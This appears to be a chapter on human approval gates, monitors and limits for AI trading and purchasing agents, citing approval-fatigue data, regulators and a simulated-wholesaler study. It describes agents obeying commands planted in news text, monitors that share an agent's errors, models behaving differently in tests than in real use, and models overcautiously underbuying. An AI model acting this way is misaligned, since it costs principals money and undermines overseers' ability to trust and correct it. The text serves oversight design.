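Hard limits contain the largest mistakes, but they allow any order within them, including a purchase based on a misread news story. A person who reviews the order first might notice the mistake. An *approval gate* is a point at which the agent must wait for a human decision. Each gate takes attention and time, so the principal has to choose where to put them.

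### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a decision is a mistake, *L* the loss it would cause, *d* the probability that the reviewer catches it, and *c* the cost of attention and delay. A review pays when

p × L × d > c.

Suppose 2% of an agent's decisions are mistakes, each mistake costs $5,000, the reviewer catches 60% of them, and a review costs $40. On average, the review saves

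0.02 × 5,000 × 0.6 = 60 dollars,

so it is worth doing. If a mistake costs only $500, the review saves $6 and isn't worth doing. With these rates, the loss has to exceed about $3,330.

A mistake here is a decision the principal would have refused if he had understood it, so a sensible trade that happens to lose doesn't count. *L* is only the part of the loss that nobody can undo. If the agent mistakenly buys $5,000 of a heavily traded share and someone notices within minutes, selling it may cost a few dollars, but if the agent pays $5,000 to the wrong recipient, the whole amount may be gone.

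In the $10,000 account with a $1,500 loss budget, a $40 review is never worthwhile at a 2% error rate, since it would save only $18 on average even if a mistake used up the whole budget. The principal therefore needs to find the decisions where mistakes are more common. Suppose software can flag the 10% of orders that contain 80% of the mistakes. The error rate among flagged orders is then 16%, and reviewing one with $500 at stake saves $48 on average, which is more than the review costs.

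The principal can review several orders together. If ten $500 orders belong to one plan, reviewing the plan once for $40 saves $60 compared with reviewing each order separately, as long as he still catches 60% of the mistakes.

### How often people catch mistakes

The 60% is probably the most optimistic number in the example. People tend to accept what a machine proposes without checking it (*automation bias*), and they check less carefully after many requests (*approval fatigue*). The best recent data come from coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command.

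Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

With a detection rate of 13.6%, checking an order for a $5,000 mistake saves $13.60 on average instead of $60. At 5%, it saves $5. Fatigue explains the decline during the session, but the testers missed more than four fifths of the dangerous commands even at the start, possibly because of automation bias. They also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and a principal would probably check an order involving his own savings more carefully.

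Anthropic ran the same commands through a *classifier*, a separate automated check that blocks risky actions. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through. Having a human review the commands after the classifier would therefore have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and this comparison doesn't include the harmless commands the classifier would have blocked. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant confirmation requests don't make people safe. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the classifier, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

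Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. These figures don't measure how many mistakes people catch, because most commands are harmless and users may reject a sound plan when they prefer another approach. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with one step of it, which is another reason to review orders together.

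Users also switch off approval requests that come too often. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed Claude Code's permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. A trading platform should therefore let customers turn off routine requests without turning off the few that matter.

Experienced users seem to replace approval with supervision. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, which is plausible, but many of the interruptions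 had little to do with risk. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Relying on a human to interrupt the agent works less well for trading than for programming. A programmer can often undo a bad edit, but once an order has filled, the principal already owns the shares. Interruption can still help when an agent builds a large position through many small orders.

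The same study looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%), although complex tasks may offer more opportunities for mistakes. Agents trading cryptocurrency for profit were among the most autonomous, averaging 7.7 out of 10. Claude made all these ratings, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

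A firm can measure how often its reviewers catch bad requests by occasionally inserting one that the software won't carry out even if it is approved. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 such requests, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. This estimate is rough, but far better than assuming that everyone reads what they approve.

### Which decisions need approval

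Human approval is most useful when mistakes are likely or hard to undo and waiting would do little harm. For the $10,000 account, this suggests the following rules.

| Decision | Example | Approval? |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of risk | The first option trade | Yes |
| Larger limit | Raising the exposure limit from $4,800 to $6,000 | Yes |
| More risk after a loss | Any order that raises exposure once the account has lost $500 | Yes |
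| Irreversible step | A transfer out of the account or a nonrefundable purchase | Yes, above a small amount |
| Ordinary trade | Buying $500 of a permitted fund | No |
| Less risk | Selling shares or closing a borrowed position | No |

The principal should approve any new kind of risk, because the agent has no record with it and nobody knows how often it will be wrong. He should also approve any increase in a limit, since a larger limit affects every later order and can lead to a much bigger loss than a single trade. Purchases after a loss need approval too, because the agent may be trying to win the money back or its estimates may be wrong, and the principal has less left to lose. He can exempt purchases that return a broad fund to a fixed share of the account, since he has already approved that rule.

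The agent should not need approval to reduce risk. If it has to wait overnight before selling, the principal remains exposed to the loss it is trying to avoid. The software should measure risk across the whole account, including hedges. The mandate can also list holdings that the agent must not sell without approval, such as those whose sale would trigger a large tax bill.

The order-processing software, rather than the model, should determine which orders need approval, because the model can misclassify a risky order as routine. Robinhood (2026) promises that agents will preview share orders "when appropriate", which is weaker than blocking the order until the customer answers.

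Repeated refusals by the software are another useful trigger for human approval. When the classifier blocks Claude Code three times in a row or twenty times in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. A trading agent whose orders keep breaking its limits has probably misunderstood something, and the principal should find out before the agent tries again.

### What a request should show

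Suppose the account has fallen from $10,000 to $9,300 and holds $3,000 of shares. These include 10 shares of one company that the agent bought at $100 each and that now trade at $90. The agent wants to buy 11 more for $990. The order fits every hard limit, but it adds risk after a loss, so the software asks the principal to approve it. The software estimates the worst plausible loss by assuming that this company falls 20% overnight and the other shares fall 10%.

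| | Keep the 10 shares | Buy 11 more | Sell all 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in this company | $900 | $1,890 | $0 |
| Total exposure | $3,000 | $3,990 | $2,100 |
| Worst plausible loss | $390 | $588 | $210 |
| Loss budget left after that loss | $410 | $212 | $590 |

The request should also state that the account has lost $700 of its $1,500 budget, and that $100 of that loss came from this company. The agent should give its reason last, with the price gain it expects and its evidence for that gain, so that the principal sees the figures before the argument.

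The column for selling matters because a yes-or-no choice about the purchase leaves out the option to sell. A principal who refuses the purchase may think he has been careful, but he still owns $900 of a falling share that he might not buy today.

An approval should cover one order, such as an order to buy 11 shares at no more than $91 each before 3 p.m. If the price has reached $95 by the time the principal answers, the agent has to ask again.

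### Figures from the broker

The software should take every account figure in the approval request directly from the broker. Finder warns that an agent may misread a price or report a position it doesn't hold. Suppose the agent's history shows a purchase of 50 shares, but a stop order sold them overnight. If the principal approves "sell 50 shares" based on the agent's summary, an account that permits short selling will end up short 50 shares. The software should check the holdings when it prepares the request and again just before it sends the order. If the agent's figures differ from the broker's, the software should block orders that add risk until someone finds the reason.

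This also separates trading from record-keeping, both of which Leeson controlled at Barings. The same arrangement can fail with an AI agent that doesn't intend to deceive, because one wrong balance in its history can affect both its trades and its reports. Xia and colleagues make the related argument that explanations need structured logs of decisions to faithfully reflect what the agent did.

Loss reports should follow the same rule. With a $1,500 budget, the software could notify the principal when the account has lost $500, $1,000 and the full $1,500. Each report should include open positions at current prices, all fees and the cost of the model. It should measure from the same starting date every time, because an agent that chooses the period can nearly always find one in which it made money. The report should also list orders the software refused and mistakes that made a profit, since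 they may lose money next time.

The principal should also receive the broker's own notices, in an inbox the agent can't access. Robinhood sends trade confirmations and account statements that cover what the agent does even when the customer isn't looking at the app.

### If nobody answers

The agent should never treat the principal's silence as permission to put more of his money at risk. If he doesn't answer a request to buy, the request expires and the agent does nothing. If the agent asks whether to keep a position that has exceeded a limit and he doesn't answer by the deadline, the agent reduces the position to the limit.

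Some decisions can lose the principal money whether the agent acts or waits. Suppose an advertising contract renews on Friday for $3,000 unless someone cancels it. If the agent waits for an answer, it spends the money. The agent should therefore cancel if the principal doesn't reply in time, and its request for approval should state this default and the deadline. The principal might prefer the agent to pay a bill with a late penalty, but he needs to put that in the mandate beforehand.

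The agent also shouldn't keep resubmitting a request until the principal approves it. If he has a 10% chance of approving a bad trade each time he sees it, and each decision is independent, five requests give the trade a 41% chance of being approved at least once. The agent should resubmit a request he has refused or left unanswered only if something relevant has changed, and it should state what changed.

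### Approval in fast markets

One objection to requiring approval is that markets move faster than people answer. Suppose an agent expects a price gain of 1%, and the remaining gain halves every 30 minutes as other traders react to the same news. After about 85 minutes, it is down to 0.14%, the cost of a round trip in the earlier example. A principal who checks his phone at lunch will often approve a trade that is no longer worth making. Waiting for approval also delays coding agents. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes human review as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

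People can approve limits in advance instead of reviewing each trade. For example, the principal might allow the agent to buy up to $1,500 of three named funds until Friday, at no more than 2% above today's price. The agent can then act within seconds, and the order system rejects anything outside these terms. If the review costs $40 and covers 20 trades, that is $2 per trade.

Robinhood's separate account for agents is a simple version of the same idea. Agents can trade there without approval of each transaction, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. Without borrowing or short sales, the customer can lose no more than the deposit on these trades.

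A principal who approves trades in advance can't judge each one or know what the market will look like when the agent makes it. The approval should therefore have an expiry date and lapse early if, say, volatility doubles. Advance approval works best for a familiar strategy. For a new kind of risk, a closer look by the principal is usually worth missing a few good trades.

Many of the trades that can't wait reduce risk, and those need no approval. If the agent asks the principal to approve added risk within ten minutes, the principal should be more careful, because someone who had planted false news for the agent to read would also want a quick decision.

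### What regulators expect

American brokerage rules don't require a human to approve each trade an AI agent makes. But FINRA's *GenAI*, part of the regulator's 2026 oversight report, lists agents acting "without human validation and approval" among the risks. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. FINRA's existing rules, including Rule 3110's requirement for a reasonably designed system of supervision, apply whatever technology a firm uses.

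In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert reports that FINRA's member firms are beginning to explore agents that execute trades with varying degrees of human oversight. He notes that agents may be less transparent and predictable than traditional supervision assumes, but his post creates no new requirements. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, wants firms to have people who are accountable for AI processes and look at the results, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. Firms would need to give those people time to look.

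The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes senior managers personally accountable for their areas of the business.

Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* points out that the European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents. Article 14 of the act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions automation bias, but the act's list of high-risk financial uses covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, not trading. The rules on algorithmic trading therefore matter more here, and under ESMA's reading, a firm can't avoid them by adding a confirmation button.

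### Who bears the loss

The principal normally bears the loss, whether or not he approved the trade. Under the terms in Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, customers bear all the risk of their agents' orders and must monitor the positions themselves, and the company doesn't supervise or audit the outside agents they connect. But a customer who approved a trade may have a weaker case if he later argues that he never wanted it.

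These terms don't settle every question of liability. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), written by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, explains that American law is unsettled on whether an agent that trades for a retail customer is giving investment advice. If it is, the legal adviser could be the agent's developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the software. Laws against market manipulation usually depend on intent, and it's unclear whose intent counts when the agent chose the orders. The lawyers expect developers, platforms and users to dispute responsibility for years unless Congress steps in. On June 23, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC how it plans to police agentic trading, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, which describes liability as their central concern.

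Suppose the principal approves a purchase because the agent's request gave the wrong size for his current position. Under Robinhood's terms, he would bear the loss. Any claim against the developer would depend on the developer's contract and on law that courts haven't yet applied to such cases. If this happens at a company, the company loses the money and the employee who approved the trade may be blamed, but if he receives 200 requests a day, blaming him won't make the next loss less likely.

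The principal should keep each approval request exactly as he saw it, with the broker's figures, his answer, the time and the model version. If he approved 50 shares and the broker's record shows an order for 500, he can prove that the error happened after his decision.

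## Where does the comparison with human traders and trading firms hold, and where does it fail?

Most of what we know about trading losses comes from human traders, such as the households that traded too often or the trader who ruined Barings. An AI agent has no savings or career to lose, and it retains only what its software passes on. Lessons about the trades themselves still apply to it, but lessons that depend on the trader's personal stakes or memory may not.

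### Lessons that depend only on the bets

| Lesson from human trading | Verdict for AI agents |
|---|---|
| Positions that are too large can ruin an account even with an edge | Holds, because the chance of ruin depends only on the odds and the stakes |
| Frequent trading uses up returns | Holds, and an agent can run up the costs much faster |
| Someone who shares in the gains but not the losses takes too much risk | Holds, but the incentive comes from the prompt or the training reward instead of a bonus |
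| Nobody should both trade and keep the records | Holds, if the check doesn't share the agent's errors |

An agent without fear or greed might trade better than a person. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* compares its second fleet of agents with 1,961 human customers of Hyperliquid, the exchange whose prices the agents traded on. The figures cover periods of four to seven days in August 2026.

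| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Round trips that made money | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Trades that bet on a rising price | 78% | 60% |
| Median exposure as a share of the account | 9.6% | 2.2% |

The comparison probably overstates how well human traders do. They came from the exchange's leaderboard and had at least $1,000 in their accounts, so the sample may leave out many who had already lost their money. A few days of falling prices would also hurt the agents more than the human traders, because the agents bet on rising prices in more of their trades. Even so, the comparison provides no evidence that a lack of emotions helps agents avoid losses.

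### Do models inherit human biases?

Ouyang and Sui suggest that models trade like people because they learned from human-written text, including market histories and reports of how investors reacted. If so, a model could reproduce a human bias without feeling anything. Alternatively, the prompt and the rest of the context may create the behaviour each time, in which case small changes in the prompt should matter a lot and different models needn't share a bias.

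The evidence from simulated markets is mixed. Ouyang and Sui's markets formed bubbles on average, but *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that its agents didn't reproduce the large bubbles of human experiments. The agents' written strategies varied less than people's and relied more on what the asset was worth. Ouyang and Sui's results also vary widely between two versions of Llama. That difference is hard to explain by human text alone, since both versions presumably learned from a great deal of it.

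*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve freely downloadable models in games that economists have long used to study people. In one, four players each decide how much of 20 points to put into a common pool. Eight of eleven models began with contributions close to those of people, but none was close after ten rounds. In another game, one model cooperated 58 percentage points less often when the prompt listed the two actions in the opposite order.

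That was an extreme case. The models responded mostly to what the prompt told them and only occasionally to how it was presented. Changes in content, such as telling the agent that it was self-interested, affected behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, compared with 8 of 71 for changes that only presented the same information differently.

Bin Tareaf also tested whether models calculate or repeat what they have read. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both normally get nothing. People often reject low offers anyway. In the altered version, the second player received 40 points for rejecting, so a player trying to maximize points should have rejected any offer below 40. Only one model set its threshold for rejecting offers at 40. Another had no threshold in the ordinary game, and in the altered game it adopted the one typical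 of people, not 40, as one would expect from a model that repeats a familiar result.

So both views seem partly right. Models have learned human patterns, and the context largely determines which ones appear. The models in these games were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so a frontier model may rely more on calculation and less on imitating people.

Random price moves can make live trading data appear to reflect human psychology. In the second DX fleet, 43% of positions had a price move of at least 3% in their favour within a day of opening, and about half of those positions closed at a loss. This could be mistaken for a human trader's reluctance to take profits, but if prices had moved at random, with the volatility measured before each trade, about 42% of positions would have reached the same 3% at some point in the day. Choosing the best moment in hindsight shows gains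 that nobody could have predicted.

The cause of a bias matters to a principal because some remedies depend on it. A trading firm can threaten a trader's bonus or job, but in an agent's prompt the same threat is only more text, and it may push the agent towards a large bet to recover the loss. A firm can also send a trader home for a week to calm down. The same break does nothing for an agent that restarts with the same history, because it reads about the same losses again. A stop order at the broker works for both traders and agents, whatever the cause of the bias.

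### One mistake in many accounts

A hundred copies of one model are much less diverse than a firm's hundred traders, who have different training and experience. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for correlated results implies that a hundred copies are equivalent to only about two independent analysts.

Human traders also follow each other into bad trades, but correlated mistakes spread more easily among AI agents because a flaw in one model can reach every account that uses it on the same day. Nearly half of the first DX fleet bought the same memecoin within an hour.

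Even a cautious rule can deepen a crash when many accounts follow it. If 100,000 accounts each sold the $710 of shares from the volatility-targeting example at roughly the same time, the sales would total about $71 million. The market for a very large company's shares could absorb that easily, but a smaller company's share price might fall further and trigger another round of sales. The agent's estimate of how far a price can jump past its stop should allow for this, because past prices come from a market with fewer agents.

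### What central banks and regulators say

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how firms across the financial system may build up similar positions if many of them use the same few models or data sets. A shock could then force those with borrowed money to sell at the same time. The report also raises the possibility that a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. But AI could also help firms manage their risks better, and more customised investments could make portfolios less alike.

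These warnings were about the future. In April 2026, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, told a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a risk to the whole system, but that the risks could increase quickly. She also reports in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that the Bank's financial policy committee had asked the Bank to do more work on agents in payments and markets.

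In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Breeden (2026) warns that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drift. Breeden suggests studying market-wide kill switches for faulty AI models, and also raises the idea of building public policy goals into agents' objectives. Such goals could conflict with a principal's interests, because an agent that refrains from selling in a crash to steady the market leaves its principal with a larger loss if prices keep falling.

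The International Monetary Fund's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) similarly warns that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting to the same information. It recommends that supervisors map which strategies are likely to move together and include the speed of AI trading in stress tests.

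In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed 12 voluntary practices for firms. The proposal, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), covers areas such as testing, human oversight and dependence on outside suppliers. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, it also warns that shared models and data could lead to herding in a downturn.

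None of these documents measures how much AI agents have moved a market. *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, aims to study this by letting language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. Official accounts may also miss some agent trading. Breeden's evidence that autonomous AI mostly does lower-risk work such as research covers trading firms, but Robinhood's customers already let agents place orders.

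### Speed, misleading text and weak checks

An agent acts much faster than a human trader, as does a trading firm's software, such as Knight Capital's router. Lessons from electronic trading firms, above all the need for automatic blocks, therefore apply to agents better than lessons from human traders. Breeden also considers it unrealistic to involve a human in every action an agent takes.

An agent can also be manipulated by the text it reads. A human trader can believe a false news story, but he is unlikely to obey a sentence in it that tells him to sell everything. A language model receives both its principal's instructions and the news story as text, so it may treat a command in the story as if it came from its principal. An attacker who finds wording that works on one copy of the model can try it on every other copy. The best protection is again a hard limit, which the text can't change.

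A monitor that reviews each order may be a weaker check than a bank's separate risk desk if it is built on the same model as the agent and given the same news, because it may find the same bad argument convincing. Suppose 2% of the agent's orders are mistakes and the monitor catches 90% of the errors that its developer plants in a test. If it also caught 90% of the agent's real mistakes, only 0.2% of all orders would be uncaught mistakes. But if it scored 90% on the test and missed 70% of the real mistakes, the figure would be 1.4%, seven times as high.

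The developer should measure the monitor on mistakes the agent has made. Using another company's model as the monitor may help, although it may have learned from much of the same text. A simple program that compares the order with the broker's figures checks less, but its result doesn't depend on what a news story says.

### Buying too little

The comparison with traders also fails outside trading, where doing nothing when in doubt may not be a safe default. A trading agent can usually sell its shares and wait in cash. If an agent that buys inventory for a shop waits, the shop may run out of goods to sell and steadily lose money.

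Suppose a case of vegetables earns 5 dollars if it sells today and costs 1 dollar in storage and waste if it doesn't. The most profitable stock is the level at which

P(demand ≤ stock) = 5 / (5 + 1) ≈ 83%.

If demand averages 100 cases with a standard deviation of 20 and roughly follows a bell curve, the agent should stock about 119 cases, which earns an average profit of 470 dollars. Stocking 160 cases still earns about 440 dollars on average, but stocking 60 earns only about 299. Ordering too few cases out of caution lowers profit more than ordering too many, because each missed sale costs more than each unsold case.

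Language models seem to make this mistake. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 models run the buying desk of a simulated fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 days. Each morning, the agent could search the business records, compare suppliers' offers, place orders and write notes for the next day. The researchers used six businesses under three conditions each and scored 859 runs.

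The models were compared with a fixed rule that estimated demand from the past 14 days and ordered enough to cover it until the next delivery, plus a buffer of a day and a half.

| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Program with perfect knowledge of the future | $16,923 |
| Program based on wholesalers' practices | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $7,703 |
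| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $7,275 |
| Fixed rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI), the lowest score | −$8,667 |

Only these three models did better than the fixed rule on average. The researchers examined nine of the 16 models in more detail, and all nine bought 5% to 42% less than the rule did. Runs that bought less tended to earn less, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

The correlation alone doesn't prove that small orders caused the low profits. A business that has lost customers needs less stock, and one that has lost money can afford less. GPT-6 Astra also bought less than the rule and still earned more, so profit didn't depend only on how much was bought.

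Bansal and colleagues got better evidence from a replay. They picked 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had run out of a product and noted that it needed more. The models raised their orders in only 8 of the 50. When the researchers reran these episodes with the orders that the notes called for, the result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, which is large given that the reference buyer's profit is only about 3% of sales.

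The cost of underbuying can also go unrecorded. If customers want 100 cases and the agent stocks 60, the records show only the 60 it sold. An agent that forecasts from those records will see no reason to order more. The fixed rule had a built-in correction for this, which gave it an advantage over models that had to work it out.

Bad forecasts are only part of the explanation. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down an estimate of demand, it stocked less than 60% of that estimate. GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven straight days, then ran out again on nine of the next ten days. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, by contrast, agents acted on their forecasts more consistently than people do, possibly because they gave a forecast and an order in the same reply, while the buyer had to turn a note into separate orders over many mornings.

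The damage was harder to see when it came weeks later. In two of the three conditions, restaurants and caterers reduced their future orders after incomplete deliveries. The agent could prevent this by switching on a protection that filled the gaps locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price. The models linked falling orders to their own incomplete deliveries in only 69 of 323 runs under these conditions, and in only 12 of those 69 did they protect all their customers within three days of writing down the link. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand on day 33 and didn't switch on the protection until day 71.

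Memory is part of the problem, because each morning began as a new conversation and the agent knew about earlier decisions only from its notes and the records. A human buyer who forgot to write something down would probably still remember the empty shelves. Notes also don't guarantee consistency. In one run, a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, saw a customer place a normal order for onions after an incomplete delivery. It drew the wrong conclusion, reversed its earlier analysis and switched off customer protection 31 times over two days. The resulting loss of future orders cost the business about $4,200.

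Risk aversion may not explain all of this. The study shows that the models bought too little, but not why, and it covers one kind of simulated business, with tasks chosen because delayed effects matter in them. Buying too little costs the principal money whatever the cause, so his mandate for a purchasing agent should include a minimum as well as a maximum, for instance that no important product may be out of stock for more than 5% of opening hours. He could also have a fixed rule place the orders and let the agent change them by up to 20%.

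The same applies to savings. If the principal wants half of his 10,000 dollars in a fund that should earn 5% a year more than cash, an agent that never invests costs him 250 dollars a year on average, even though it never reports a loss. But caution was right for the football bettors in KellyBench, because they had no edge. Before a principal pushes an agent to take more risk, he needs evidence that the extra risk should earn him more on average.

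### Thousands of trial runs

Unlike a human trader, an AI agent can be put through the same situation many times. A developer can restore the same account, prices and history, then run the decision again, changing one thing at a time. This can show how often the agent breaks a limit, or whether it gives a different answer when asked the same question twice. When the DX group replayed 416 situations, it found that model families differed greatly in how stable their choices were, even though the quality of their decisions was similar.

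Replays can also help train an agent. Bansal and colleagues restored late mornings from earlier runs and had Qwen3.8-27B continue from there, rewarding it when it earned more than the original run. In a business it hadn't seen, the trained model protected its customers more consistently, reversing that protection once per run on average, down from 5.8 times before training. Its average result improved by $1,489, but with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain may be luck. Training didn't make it better at planning ahead. It still lost $4,495 per run, partly because it kept too little stock and relied on expensive emergency purchases.

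If an agent makes no serious mistake in 1,000 independent replays of a trading day, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 0.3% a day at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would have a 53% chance of making at least one over 250 trading days. Replaying past prices also doesn't show how the market would have responded to the agent's orders, and Breeden notes evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

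The results also apply only to the version tested. A human trader rarely changes overnight, but a developer can replace an agent's model between one trading day and the next. The principal should have the tests rerun after every such change and keep the account small until the new version passes.
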